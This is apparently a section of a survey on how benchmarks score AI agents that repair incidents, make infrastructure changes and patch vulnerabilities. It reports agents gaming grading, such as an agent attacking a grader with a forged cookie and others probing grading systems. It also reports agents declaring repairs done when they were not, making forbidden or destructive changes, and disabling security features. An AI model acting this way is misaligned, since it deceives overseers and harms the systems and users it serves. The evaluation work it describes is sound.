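The restart in the top row is a problem for benchmarks. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that only restarts programs can pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems, because restarting clears the alert and leaves the defect in place. In *ITBench*, Jha and colleagues (2025) reported that agents built on the leading models of the time resolved 11.4% of its reliability scenarios. The two figures cover different problems, but passing a check that a restart loop can pass so often is weak evidence of an agent's skill.

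SREGym also includes failures that outlast their trigger. In one of its 90 problems, the application times out a request after 50 milliseconds and retries it up to 30 times. A brief processor overload makes all requests time out together, and the retries then keep the system overloaded after the processor has recovered. A check of the processor alone would miss this failure. For problems like this, SREGym continues monitoring the system to check that it stays recovered.

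The way an evaluator injects a fault affects what can count as a repair. Clark and colleagues object to tools such as Chaos Mesh, which create symptoms like dropped network packets, because the only true remedy is to switch off the tool. The same objection applies to R2Act, whose faults all came from Chaos Mesh. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent can find and disable the programs that inject the faults. SREGym hides these programs from the agent.

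Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, with and without unrelated background disturbances. Agents repaired between 40% and 79% of the failures. Repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis, and still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to a common remedy without identifying the cause. Others made repeated attempts. For example, Stratus running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

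SREGym does not penalize failed attempts, provided that the system ends up healthy. In production, each failed attempt is another change to a service that customers are using. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can work unsupervised should therefore record every change it makes during the repair.

### Outcome and safety gates

Incident-Arena consists of 20 hand-written tasks. Thirteen use a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, six use the business software FrappeERP, and one uses Saleor, an online-shop platform. The researchers break a setting, the state of the running system or the program itself while simulated users keep sending requests. The agent has an hour. It can read metrics and logs, but its permissions to make changes are narrow and vary by task.

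When the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of time, the repair has to pass two gates. The **outcome gate** measures latency, error rate and the share of useful responses for three minutes under fresh traffic. The researchers based its limits on measurements of the healthy system taken before any agent ran. The **safety gate** restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data and safeguards intact, which rules out shortcuts such as emptying a queue or turning off traffic. If any evidence is missing, the repair fails.

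In 1,236 of the 3,000 trials, the repair passed one of the two gates and failed the other. An evaluation with a single gate would have passed many of those repairs.

Fu and colleagues tested the gates as well as the agents. On each task they ran a scripted reference repair (the oracle) and an agent that did nothing. All 20 reference repairs passed and all 20 do-nothing runs failed, so every task is solvable and none resolves on its own. These checks can't show that the gates accept every valid repair. But the gates don't seem to require the reference repair, because 73 of the 1,329 trials in which the agent did not fully carry it out still passed.

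In a further test, a hidden process broke one database again about once a second, so no repair could hold. The agent reported that it had resolved the fault in 11 of 17 trials, and the outcome gate failed all 11. In each of these trials, the agent had tested the database with a write that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. One successful test is therefore weak evidence of a repair, even when the agent reports it honestly.

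### Results from 3,000 trials

The researchers tested ten models, running each one three times per task at every available level of reasoning effort. They report a headline pass rate of 64.3% for the best configuration. Their conclusion gives 65% for GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort, but their detailed results show that it passed 36 of 60 trials, or 60%. The headline figure may leave out four trials, since 36 out of 56 is 64.3%. Averaged over all effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%.

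Those averages overstate how far a company could rely on either agent. Fu and colleagues also estimated the chance that an agent would pass the same task three times in a row, which was 41% for GPT-6 Astra and 35% for Claude Opus 5.5.

They sorted 1,948 failures by cause. A failure can appear in more than one row of the table.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| An injected fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
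| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared success while the service was outside its limits | 756 |
| The agent changed something outside the permitted list | 448 |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 |

Most of the changes outside the permitted list (261 of the 439 cases with a detailed record) were to a different subsystem from the one at fault. The agent chose the right setting but pushed it past its limit in only 57 cases.

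The models also failed in different ways. GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Sol ran out of time in a quarter to a third of their failures. Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.7 and three others made forbidden changes in a similar share of theirs. For an agent with write access, a forbidden change is more worrying than a timeout, but a single pass rate counts both simply as failures. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, avoids this by giving each run one of four labels: clean success, dangerous success (the service works but the agent damaged something else), clean failure or destructive failure.

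### Why complete repairs failed

Agents often failed even when they took the right actions. In 1,638 of the 2,967 trials with a usable record, the agent carried out every action in the reference repair, but only 966 of those 1,638 trials (59%) passed.

Of the 672 trials that did not pass, 340 failed only the outcome gate. In some, the agent declared success while a restart was still under way or a queue was still draining. More often, the fault had left damage behind, such as a backlog or duplicate records, and the service could not return to normal until somebody cleared it. In most of these trials, the service stayed outside its limits for the whole grading period. The scripted repairs took the same actions and passed, possibly because they ran before as much damage had built up.

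Another 329 failed a safety check, typically because the agent kept changing things after fixing the fault. In 145 trials it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38 it set the number of database connections correctly, then raised it above the permitted maximum.

Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern within 11 of 12 tasks, so the difference is not just due to harder tasks taking longer. They conclude that an agent should check its repair under load and then leave it alone. But an agent that still sees errors has a reason to keep working, so the delay may be a result of a failing repair as well as a cause.

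The evidence that agents stop too soon is stronger on the 12 tasks with more than one fault. In 595 trials of these tasks, the agent carried out only part of the reference repair. It declared the job complete in 549 of those trials, but only 15 of the 595 passed. An engineer who relied on that declaration would usually have closed the incident with a fault still in the system.

More reasoning improved the pass rate only slightly. Among the eight models with five effort levels, it rose from 39% at the lowest level to 44% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38.

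### Agents and human administrators

None of these figures shows how well a person would have done on the same tasks. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for databases. Its 106 scenarios run on live PostgreSQL databases with active workloads. To count as a safe pass, a repair must achieve measurable recovery or removal of the fault without breaking a safety constraint.

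Human database administrators achieved a safe pass in 93.4% of the scenarios (roughly 99), compared with 17.9% (roughly 19) for the best automated system.

Of 848 runs by eight automated systems, 32.7% reached the right diagnosis, 19.6% achieved a successful outcome and 12.4% achieved a safe pass. If every safe pass was also a successful outcome, more than a third of the successful repairs broke a safety constraint. The safe pass rate was 19.6% on the easier scenarios and 7.6% on the harder ones.

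The high human score shows that the scenarios are solvable and the safety rules reasonable, which a low agent score alone could not show. The current size of the gap between humans and agents is less certain. Chen and colleagues published their results in July 2026, and two of their systems ran on GPT-5.5, a generation behind the GPT-6 models in Incident-Arena. The comparison also covers only one kind of work on one database system.

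*SRE-Marathon* found similar results for services in continuous operation. It gave agents a stream of overlapping faults and noisy alerts, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located the faults but, as the load increased, rarely repaired them in time.

### Fixed checks and LLM judges

Incident-Arena and *SRE-Marathon* use fixed checks, which compute a verdict from recorded system state by the same rule every time. An agent cannot change the verdict with a persuasive explanation, and another evaluator can reproduce the result. But somebody has to decide in advance what to measure, and the check misses any problem outside those measurements. For example, ITBench's alert check is reproducible but still passes a restart loop.

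An LLM judge can assess qualities that are hard to write rules for, such as whether an agent had good reason to try a particular action. There is now some evidence about how well judges agree with people, at least on root causes. SREGym's judge answers nine yes-or-no questions about a written diagnosis, grouped under the location of the fault, its nature and its scope. Clark and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of one expert on 100 diagnoses. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the judge and the expert agreed on 95, a kappa of 0.90. This is higher agreement than two human labellers reached on the GitHub and Atlassian reports in CloudIR-Bench.

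The other judges agreed less closely with the expert, even with the same questions. GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.70 with the expert and Kimi K2.5 reached 0.76, but the two models reached 0.94 with each other. Clark and colleagues take this to mean that the checklist matters more than the choice of model. It also means that the two models mostly disagreed with the expert about the same diagnoses, so judges that agree with each other still need to be checked against a person.

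Judges did much worse at spotting agents that tried to game the tests. Fu and colleagues had four models read the records of the same 2,272 trials. Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% as suspicious and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.12). The study had no agreed answer to compare these judgments with, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often agents cheated.

Agents do game the grading, and in this case a check on the final state alone would not have been enough. In an early version of one task, Fu and colleagues had left out instructions the agent needed to submit its work. Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading machine, using a forged cookie and a message that made the machine run the agent's code. The researchers now test each task with hostile agents before using it, and they keep the grading material out of the agent's reach.

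On balance, fixed checks on the live system should decide whether a repair passes or fails, because the results that matter there can be measured. A judge is useful for explaining failures and grading the investigation, once the evaluator has compared its judgments with engineers' on the same kind of question. Google divides the work in much the same way. If no fixed check covers some kind of harm, an engineer should review at least a sample of the repairs that passed.

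### What small task sets cannot show

Live tasks take a lot of work to build, so most benchmarks have few of them. *AOI* used a version of AIOpsLab with 86 tasks, only 13 of which required a mitigation. A single task therefore changes the mitigation score by almost eight percentage points.

A perfect score on a small test set is weak evidence of a high pass rate. In C and Yashwanth's *Executable Ground Truth*, six models edited faulty source code, and a program then replayed the failure to test each patch. Three models passed all five incidents. If an agent passes all of $n$ independent tests, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its true pass rate is above $0.05^{1/n}$, which is 55% for five tests. The study does show a large difference between models, since the other three passed only one incident each and failed the rest mostly by never finishing.

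Repeating the same tasks reduces uncertainty less than adding new ones. GPT-6 Astra ran 300 trials in Incident-Arena, which would give a margin of about six percentage points either way if each trial were a new task. But the trials covered only 20 tasks, and Fu and colleagues put the 95% interval at 43% to 74%. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 39% to 69%. These intervals overlap too much to establish which model is better in general.

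The intervals are so wide because the models' results vary greatly from task to task. On one task, where new records and background jobs failed, GPT-6 Astra passed every trial and Claude Opus 5.5 passed none. On another, where messages slowed down and then storage did too, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87% of trials and GPT-6 Astra passed none. A different choice of 20 tasks could easily have reversed their order. A company choosing between them would do better to build a few tasks from its own incidents than to rely on the ranking.

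Rare damage is even harder to measure. *ANI-Gamut* suggests that an agent fit for a telephone-grade network should damage existing services in no more than about one run in 100,000. After $n$ independent runs without damage, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly $3/n$. Supporting that claim would therefore take about 300,000 clean runs, while 3,000 would support only a rate below one in 1,000. No repair benchmark has close to 300,000 runs, so for severe damage an evaluator has to rely mainly on limits to what the agent can do.

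Larger test sets are starting to appear. *DiagDBench* (2026), another database benchmark, has 454 test cases annotated by experts and 6,940 more for training. Language models helped to generate them from database manuals and records of real diagnoses. Having more cases reduces the margin of error but doesn't guarantee variety. Clark and colleagues found that Claude Code, without background disturbances, both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems taken from older benchmarks. It did so for 28% on 13 problems of kinds those benchmarks lacked, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads. When a disk began to return read errors, the agents blamed the application's code, and no agent proposed checking the disk in any of the runs the researchers describe.

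## Scoring infrastructure changes

Unlike a repair, which starts from a failure that users notice, a planned change usually starts from a healthy system, so no alert clears to show that it worked. The evaluator has to check whether the change did what the engineer wanted without affecting anything else.

Suppose the online shop wants a new reporting service to read its orders database. An assistant writes the change in Terraform, a tool that creates and alters cloud resources to match a description in text files. Engineers call this practice infrastructure as code. The change contains a network rule that lets the service connect to the database and a permission that lets the service read orders.

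### One change through the checks

The table lists some ways to get this change wrong and the first check likely to catch each of them.

| Mistake in the change | First check likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| It uses a setting that does not exist | Syntax |
| It leaves out the database's identifier | Dry run |
| It opens the database to the whole internet | Policy |
| It lets reporting in but shuts checkout out | Reachability |
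| It allows queries that slow down the payment page | Canary |
| It removes the old network rule minutes before adding the new one | Full rollout |
| It lets reporting alter orders as well as read them | None, unless somebody has written a policy against it |

Terraform's validation command checks that files have correct syntax and use only settings that exist. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on CloudFormation, the equivalent tool from AWS, and found that invented settings were the second most common error. But 42.7% of the files with correct syntax still failed to deploy. A file can pass a syntax check and still fail because, for example, it names a machine image that the provider has withdrawn.

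A **dry run** with Terraform's plan command lists what the tool would create, change and destroy. It catches missing values and broken references, but somebody has to read the list to notice that a deletion is a mistake. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dry run cannot detect a mismatch with what the user wanted. It cites an AI-assisted Terraform workflow that deleted a production database, which took about 24 hours to recover.

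A policy check compares the change with written rules, such as "no database accepts connections from the internet". A reachability check works out where traffic could go after the change. It is needed because a network can accept a command and still behave wrongly, as *NetConfArena* (2026) notes.

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in its benchmark, Cornetto. The check uses Batfish, a program that simulates a network's behaviour from its configuration files. Each requirement (an invariant) is that traffic from one router can reach a destination, cannot reach it, passes through a given router on the way, or spreads over a given number of paths. The fix rate is the share of broken requirements that a proposed repair restores, and the regression rate measures the new violations it introduces. A few changed lines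 can cut off much of a network, while a long edit may do nothing, so Cornetto compares behaviour instead of configuration text. Across 231 scenarios in networks of 20 to 754 nodes, the nine models restored up to 60% of the network's state on average, but the best of them fully resolved only 25% of the scenarios.

Cornetto derives its requirements automatically from the healthy network. This suits a repair, which should restore the old behaviour, but does not quite suit a planned change, which might, for example, let a reporting service reach a database it could not reach before. The evaluator therefore has to state which requirements the change should alter and hold the others fixed.

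**Canary and full rollout.** The shop could run a canary by starting a single reporting process and watching the payment page. A canary normally measures latency and errors, which wouldn't reveal that a database is open to strangers. The full rollout adds the full load and the intermediate states of the change. Bilal and colleagues warn that a change can be correct in its final state but unsafe while engineers are applying it, so they count violations in intermediate states separately.

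The last check is whether the team can roll back the change. CloudFormation can delete in one step everything a file created. Terraform has no built-in rollback, so a failed deployment can leave half-created resources for somebody to clean up by hand.

### Deployable, intended and secure

Zhang, Pan and colleagues measured how much these three properties can differ. They gave 153 tasks to models from 2024 and 2025 and deployed the results in a real AWS account. Between 21% and 30% of first attempts deployed successfully. The models then received error messages and, if they still failed, hints from an engineer. Within 25 attempts, every model deployed more than 90% of the tasks, and the best reached 98%.

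Yet in a sample of 51 tasks, only 25.2% of the final files contained all the resources and settings the request called for. Only 8.4% of the deployable files passed every applicable security rule. The improvement was in deployment, and most of the feedback had been about deployment errors.

The security figure is easy to misread because one broken rule fails the whole file, even though files passed 75.3% of the individual rules on average. A file with a 75% chance of passing each of ten independent rules would pass all ten only about 6% of the time. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds that without human-written code scanned with the same tools, it is unclear whether a count of security findings reflects the model, the length of the files or a strict scanner.

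Newer models show the same separation. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had each model write 510 Terraform configurations for 17 AWS scenarios, then ran two scanners on the configurations with valid syntax. Checkov looked for practices such as encryption and logging, and Trivy failed any configuration with a problem of medium severity or worse. The scanner results below come from prompts that named the exact rules to follow.

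| Model | Valid syntax | Dry run succeeds, if valid | Passes Checkov | Passes Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 73% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80% | 89% | 23% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 76% | 2% | 79% |

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 was the best at syntax and by far the worst on Trivy. When the prompts did not mention security, none of the three models' configurations passed Checkov and 11 of 381 passed Trivy. The dry-run failures were less serious because, across all seven models in the study, 346 of 413 came from a variable without a value, and engineers often supply such values in a separate file.

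Counting only the first check that each file fails can hide later problems. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) sorts 186 tasks this way. Retrieval, optimization and repair cut syntax failures from 144 to 43, while dry-run failures stayed between 6 and 15. These counts show that the improvement was mainly in syntax, but a file that fails on syntax never reaches the policy check, so its security remains unknown. Some of the remaining failures came from the test setup, because four tasks needed a zip file that did not exist.

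Intent is the hardest of the three to score, partly because people rarely state it in full. Yang and colleagues rewrote 300 precise requests as things a colleague might say, such as that the database is getting slow for users in other regions. About 90% of the resulting configurations passed Terraform's validation, whether or not they matched the intended design, so passing is almost no evidence that a configuration meets the intent. The researchers compare each result with a reference design and require exact values, because two network ranges can differ by one digit and be incompatible. Like exact matching of repairs, this method penalises a different but equally good design. Testing behaviour is better where possible, for example by checking that the reporting service can read an order but cannot alter one.

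### Acting on vague instructions

An assistant can also ask what the user meant. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents do so before acting. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks based on documented incidents, vulnerabilities or tool behaviour, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a staging release. The system and the correct action stay the same for each task, while the wording varies in three ways:

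- **Intent:** how clearly the request states the action, at four levels.
- **Target:** how precisely it identifies the object, at four levels, from a full name to "the old one".
- **Blast radius:** whether the action falls on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per task and 2,208 prompts in all. The agents could run commands without approval.

Fixed checks compare the system before and after each run and set three yes-or-no values. $I$ is true if the agent performed the intended action on the right target, $W$ if it acted on a wrong target, and $O$ if it went beyond the necessary scope. Then

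$$\text{Safe success} = I \wedge \neg W \wedge \neg O, \qquad \text{Overstep} = W \vee O$$

An agent that deletes the right branch but also deletes two others gets no credit, although it would pass a check that covered only the right branch. Fu and colleagues apply a similar scope check to repairs.

The table's last two columns follow from the first two because every run in which an agent acted was either a safe success or an overstep.

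| Agent and model | Safe success | Overstep | Did not act | Overstep, as a share of runs with action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 52% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25% | 32% | 43% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 37% | 46% | 17% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 27% | 52% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 16% | 33% | 52% | 68% |

The abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs violated a boundary, and Fu and colleagues repeat this. But that range comes from the last column, which excludes runs in which the agent did nothing. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The share of all runs shows how often a request leads to a violation, while the share of runs with action shows how far to trust an agent once it acts. DeepSeek-V4 had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps because it acted so often.

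Vague targets reduced safe successes the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were safe successes when the request named the object in full, compared with 8.6% when the reference fitted several objects. Vague intent lowered the rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. Blast radius barely affected how often agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production systems, where they should have been more careful.

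How often agents exceeded the necessary scope also depended on the kind of system. They did so in 14% to 38% of runs on tasks that changed a single object, such as a branch or a build file. The rate was 60% for deployment and traffic control, and 77% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services.

These rates do not predict results at a particular company, because most of the prompts are deliberately vague, some tools are imitations of the real ones, and the models are not the strongest available. The comparisons between wordings are more dependable, since only the wording changed. They suggest that naming the exact object in every request is an easy precaution.

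### Violations and unnecessary actions

In production, access controls may stop a forbidden action, so Bilal and colleagues recommend counting attempted and executed violations separately. Suppose one agent attempts 20 forbidden actions in 1,000 changes and the controls block them all, while another attempts two and both succeed. The second agent did more damage, but the first would probably be more dangerous on a system with weaker controls.

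*SRE-Marathon* halves a run's score if the agent attempts a forbidden action, even when the controls block it. No agent made such an attempt in the benchmark's tests, although its policy software rejected a patch from Claude Code. Evidently not every rejection counts as a violation, so an evaluator has to specify in advance which ones do.

Evaluators can review the log of commands an agent executed. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each task, then used an LLM judge to look for dangerous commands. The audit flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. In 22, the agent was probing the grading system. Three were destructive, including the deletion of live database files, and two disabled a Linux security feature across a seven-machine deployment to work around one faulty profile.

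That is 0.16% of commands, but the share of trials, 16 of 515 or about 3%, is more informative because most commands in such work are harmless. Even 3% may be too low, because the researchers kept only the positive findings, so a trial without a flag may never have had a full review. For one combination, they had the logs of just one trial in 36.

An action can also be permitted but unnecessary, as when the shop's assistant restarts the database after adding the network rule. Bilal and colleagues define unnecessary actions as those beyond a minimal sufficient plan, or those that bring no benefit when the evaluator replays the task with and without them. The count should exclude precautions such as backups, which bring no benefit in a replay where nothing goes wrong.

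### The rollback profile

Once a change reaches a canary, the assistant has to decide whether to keep it. Bilal and colleagues illustrate how to score this with 40 test rollouts of an access-control change, 20 with a harmful canary and 20 with a healthy one. The figures are invented. The assistant rolls back 18 of the harmful canaries and two of the healthy ones:

$$\text{Trigger recall} = \frac{18}{20} = 0.90, \qquad \text{False-rollback rate} = \frac{2}{20} = 0.10$$

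The raw rollback rate is 20/40, or 0.50. This rate does not measure quality, because an assistant that decided by coin toss would roll back about half the canaries, and so would one that made every decision correctly. The full rollback profile adds how many of the rollbacks finished and how long the service took to recover. In the illustration, the recovery deadline is 60 seconds.

With only twenty canaries of each kind, the 95% interval is roughly 70% to 97% for the trigger recall and 3% to 30% for the false-rollback rate. The even split between harmful and healthy canaries is also artificial. If 50 of a company's 1,000 releases were harmful, an assistant with the same rates would catch 45 of them and roll back 95 healthy ones. About two thirds of its rollbacks would be mistakes, and engineers might start to override it.

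### What can be undone

A rollback helps only if it restores what the change altered. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes. Actions in the lowest class, R0, have no effect to undo. The paper's examples are from a shop.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Correcting a private settings file from a saved copy |
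| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Refunding a duplicate payment |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Replacing a deleted access credential |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending customer data to an outsider |

An agent can restore the earlier state exactly only if there is a full record of it, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The assistant can restore the old text of the shop's network rule in seconds, so the change looks like R1. But if the new rule exposed the database to the internet for ten minutes, somebody may have copied the orders, and restoring the rule would not undo that.

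Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo commands do what people expect. In Git, which records versions of files, they committed a change in the middle of a merge and then used the documented undo. This restored the files but not the record of the unfinished merge. In another test, an agent created a database table, somebody else added a row, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. A check that compared the database with its starting state would have passed, even though somebody's work had been lost.

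The researchers avoided that loss with a guard that undoes a change only if nothing has altered the same object since, and otherwise leaves it for a person. Their tests are small and artificial, but one counterexample is enough to show that an undo command does not guarantee recovery. An evaluator can use the same method by making the change, adding later work, undoing the change, and checking that the change is gone and the later work remains.

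The classes are judgments. In a review of 148 tools, one author, working with AI suggestions, agreed with the draft class for 75 and chose a higher one for 67. Testing recovery on the system in question is safer than relying on a published class.

### Later checks and successive changes

InfraBench repeats its checks after the immediate result, some under continued load, some after a restart, and some to look for leftovers. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the result lasted, and 38.9% on cleanup. These rates don't follow the same runs through successive stages. All the cleanup checks came from two tasks, so 38.9% is not a general rate, though all 18 combinations left something behind.

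One of those tasks came from a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity did not match the central registry. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped without comparing the keys. Others fixed the mismatch but made another server unreachable. The best attempts usually restored the service but left the incident record open.

Agents can also do damage while investigating. In a database recovery task, agents in 13 of the 18 combinations opened the database before copying its log of recent changes. Opening it first can erase the data needed for the recovery.

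The strongest combination, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, averaged 89.2% with partial credit but completed only 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. The second figure is more useful to an operator who inherits the system, because someone has to finish any partly completed work.

*SRE-Marathon* tests assistants on about 60 faults that start within an hour and last four to twelve minutes each. Many arrive as plausible code changes that pass the service's automated tests before they break something. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the policy software rejected. It then chose the correct rollback, but too late for the rollback to take effect. Claude Code would probably have passed a test with one fault and a generous time limit.

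The benchmark also compares the harm to users with the harm in a run where nobody intervenes. Harm is the share of failed or slow requests, weighted by traffic and added up over the run. With the model Kimi K2.5, four methods caused 24% to 51% more harm than doing nothing. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four caused less harm than doing nothing. Each figure averages only three runs, one per application, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Both models are also fairly cheap, and a stronger one might do better. Even so, every test of an agent that acts on a system should include a run without intervention as a baseline, because an agent can take many actions and still make things worse.

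### Change failure rate

Many companies already track the change failure rate of their production systems, which is the share of changes that cause a failure and need a rollback, a hotfix or another urgent repair. This rate is easy to collect and covers real work, but it has several weaknesses as a score for an assistant.

The change failure rate counts only failures that somebody notices, so a change that exposes a database counts as successful until someone finds the problem. It also gives a brief slowdown the same weight as a lost database. And it can fall while harm rises. If an assistant doubles the number of changes from 1,000 to 2,000 and 80 of them fail, the rate drops from 5% to 4%, but the company has 80 failures to deal with instead of 50.

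If a company counts rollbacks as failures, its change failure rate also depends on how readily the assistant rolls back. The assistant with the 0.90 trigger recall would roll back 140 of 1,000 releases, which gives a change failure rate of at least 14%, although only 5% of the releases were harmful. An assistant that rolled back more readily would have an even higher rate, and one that never rolled back could have a very low rate until users complained. A company that uses the rate should therefore report it with the number of changes, the severity of the failures and the rollback profile, and should separately inspect a random sample of the changes that seemed to succeed.

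## Scoring vulnerability fixes

Like other planned changes, a security fix gives no visible sign that it worked. It removes something an attacker could do, and the service looks the same to everyone else whether or not the fix succeeds.

In December 2025, the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a flaw that let strangers run commands on a web server without logging in. They rated its severity 10.0, the top of the scale, according to TechInformed. Suppose the online shop runs the affected software on 40 servers, and an assistant upgrades it and marks the ticket "remediated", a word that covers six separate claims.

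| Claim | Evidence for it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists here | The running version and settings match the published description | The scanner matched a library that the shop never loads |
| An attacker can reach it | A harmless test request gets to the flawed code from outside | Another system already blocks such requests |
| The fix removes it | Attacks that worked before the fix now fail | The fix stops one form of the attack |
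| The software still works | Tests pass and customers can still pay | The new version dropped a setting that checkout needs |
| The fix runs everywhere | All 40 servers report the new version from the running program | Two servers were offline during the rollout |
| No attacker remains | A search of the servers finds nothing an intruder left behind | Somebody broke in before the upgrade and added a login key |

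An evaluator should score each claim as true, false or unknown, so that a check nobody ran doesn't count as a pass. Benchmarks of AI-written patches mostly test whether the fix removes the flaw and whether the software still works.

### Four tests for a code patch

The basic test is to replay the exploit, an input or script that triggers the flaw, and see whether it still works. A program that no longer starts would also pass, so the replay needs controls. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) requires the exploit to work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in its small trial passed, but the researchers took the results from the agent's own transcript and did not rerun the tests. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) sorts each replay as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. A timeout or a failed build is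 inconclusive and earns no credit.

A fix should also block **variants of the exploit**. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a flaw in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. If an archive contained a file named `../escape.txt`, the library would write it outside the intended folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the folder's path, which stopped the reported attack. But if the folder was `/tmp/x/target`, the check still allowed `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, because that path begins with the same characters. The developers closed this gap more than nine years later.

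Iranmanesh and colleagues tested how often AI-written patches have such gaps by having one agent patch 101 known vulnerabilities in Java and C/C++ programs while another attacked each patched program. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacker found a new exploit after the patch had blocked the original. Some of these exploits may be the same attack in a different form, since the software checked only that they worked. Both agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

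The researchers then scored the final patches with exploits that neither agent had seen. On average across vulnerabilities, single-pass patches blocked 78% of the hidden exploits that the official fix blocks, and patches that had been through the attacks blocked 85%. The cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability. Evaluators should also hold back some exploits, because an agent can fit its patch to any exploit it has.

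**The project's existing tests** show whether the patch broke something else. *Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried six repair methods on 100 Python vulnerabilities. Of 119 patches that stopped the exploit, 15 failed the existing tests. The researchers read the other 104 and judged 98 equivalent to the developers' fixes, which suggests that checking patches against both the exploit and the existing tests works well on these projects. The models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old.

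As with the oversteps in UnderSpecBench, the rate depends on the denominator, since 15 of 119 is 13% but 15 of all 600 attempts is 2.5%. *ExploreRepair* (2026) uses the larger denominator for its "overfitting rate", the share of all vulnerabilities for which the patch stops the exploit but fails the tests.

Existing tests are often weak evidence because they may never run the code that the patch changed, as *DeepDiff* (2026) points out. **A comparison with an expert's fix** can reveal errors that those tests miss. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a PHP bug in which the call `range(9.9, '0')` crashed the interpreter. The developers' fix made the call return ten numbers counting down from 9.9, while an AI-written fix made it return an error. Both fixes stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, but only the developers' fix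 passed the new test they had written for the bug.

Across 209 such cases and three repair systems, more than 40% of the patches that blocked the exploit and passed the existing tests failed the developers' new tests. Some of these failed patches leave the flaw in place. Others, like the one for PHP, remove it but don't behave as the developers intended, and a company might accept those as a temporary measure.

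### How far patches get

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies all four tests to 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. It produces variants by fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered versions of an input. It also feeds ordinary inputs to the agent's version and an expert's version and compares the outputs. The table's average for variants was calculated from the individual results.

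| Agent and model | Blocks the original exploit | Also blocks variants | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 76% | 57% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 61% | 44% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96% | 70% | 42% |
| Average of 11 agents | 83% | 66% | 45% |

Judged on the original exploit alone, GPT-5 is 18 points ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash. On all the tests together it is slightly behind.

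Codex wrote 81 patches that blocked the original exploit but failed a later test. In 41 of them, it added a check near where the program crashed without fixing the cause. An agent called Buttercup stopped one overflow by deleting the whole feature that contained it. The spending limit was not the main obstacle, since increasing it from $5 to $25 per task raised Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

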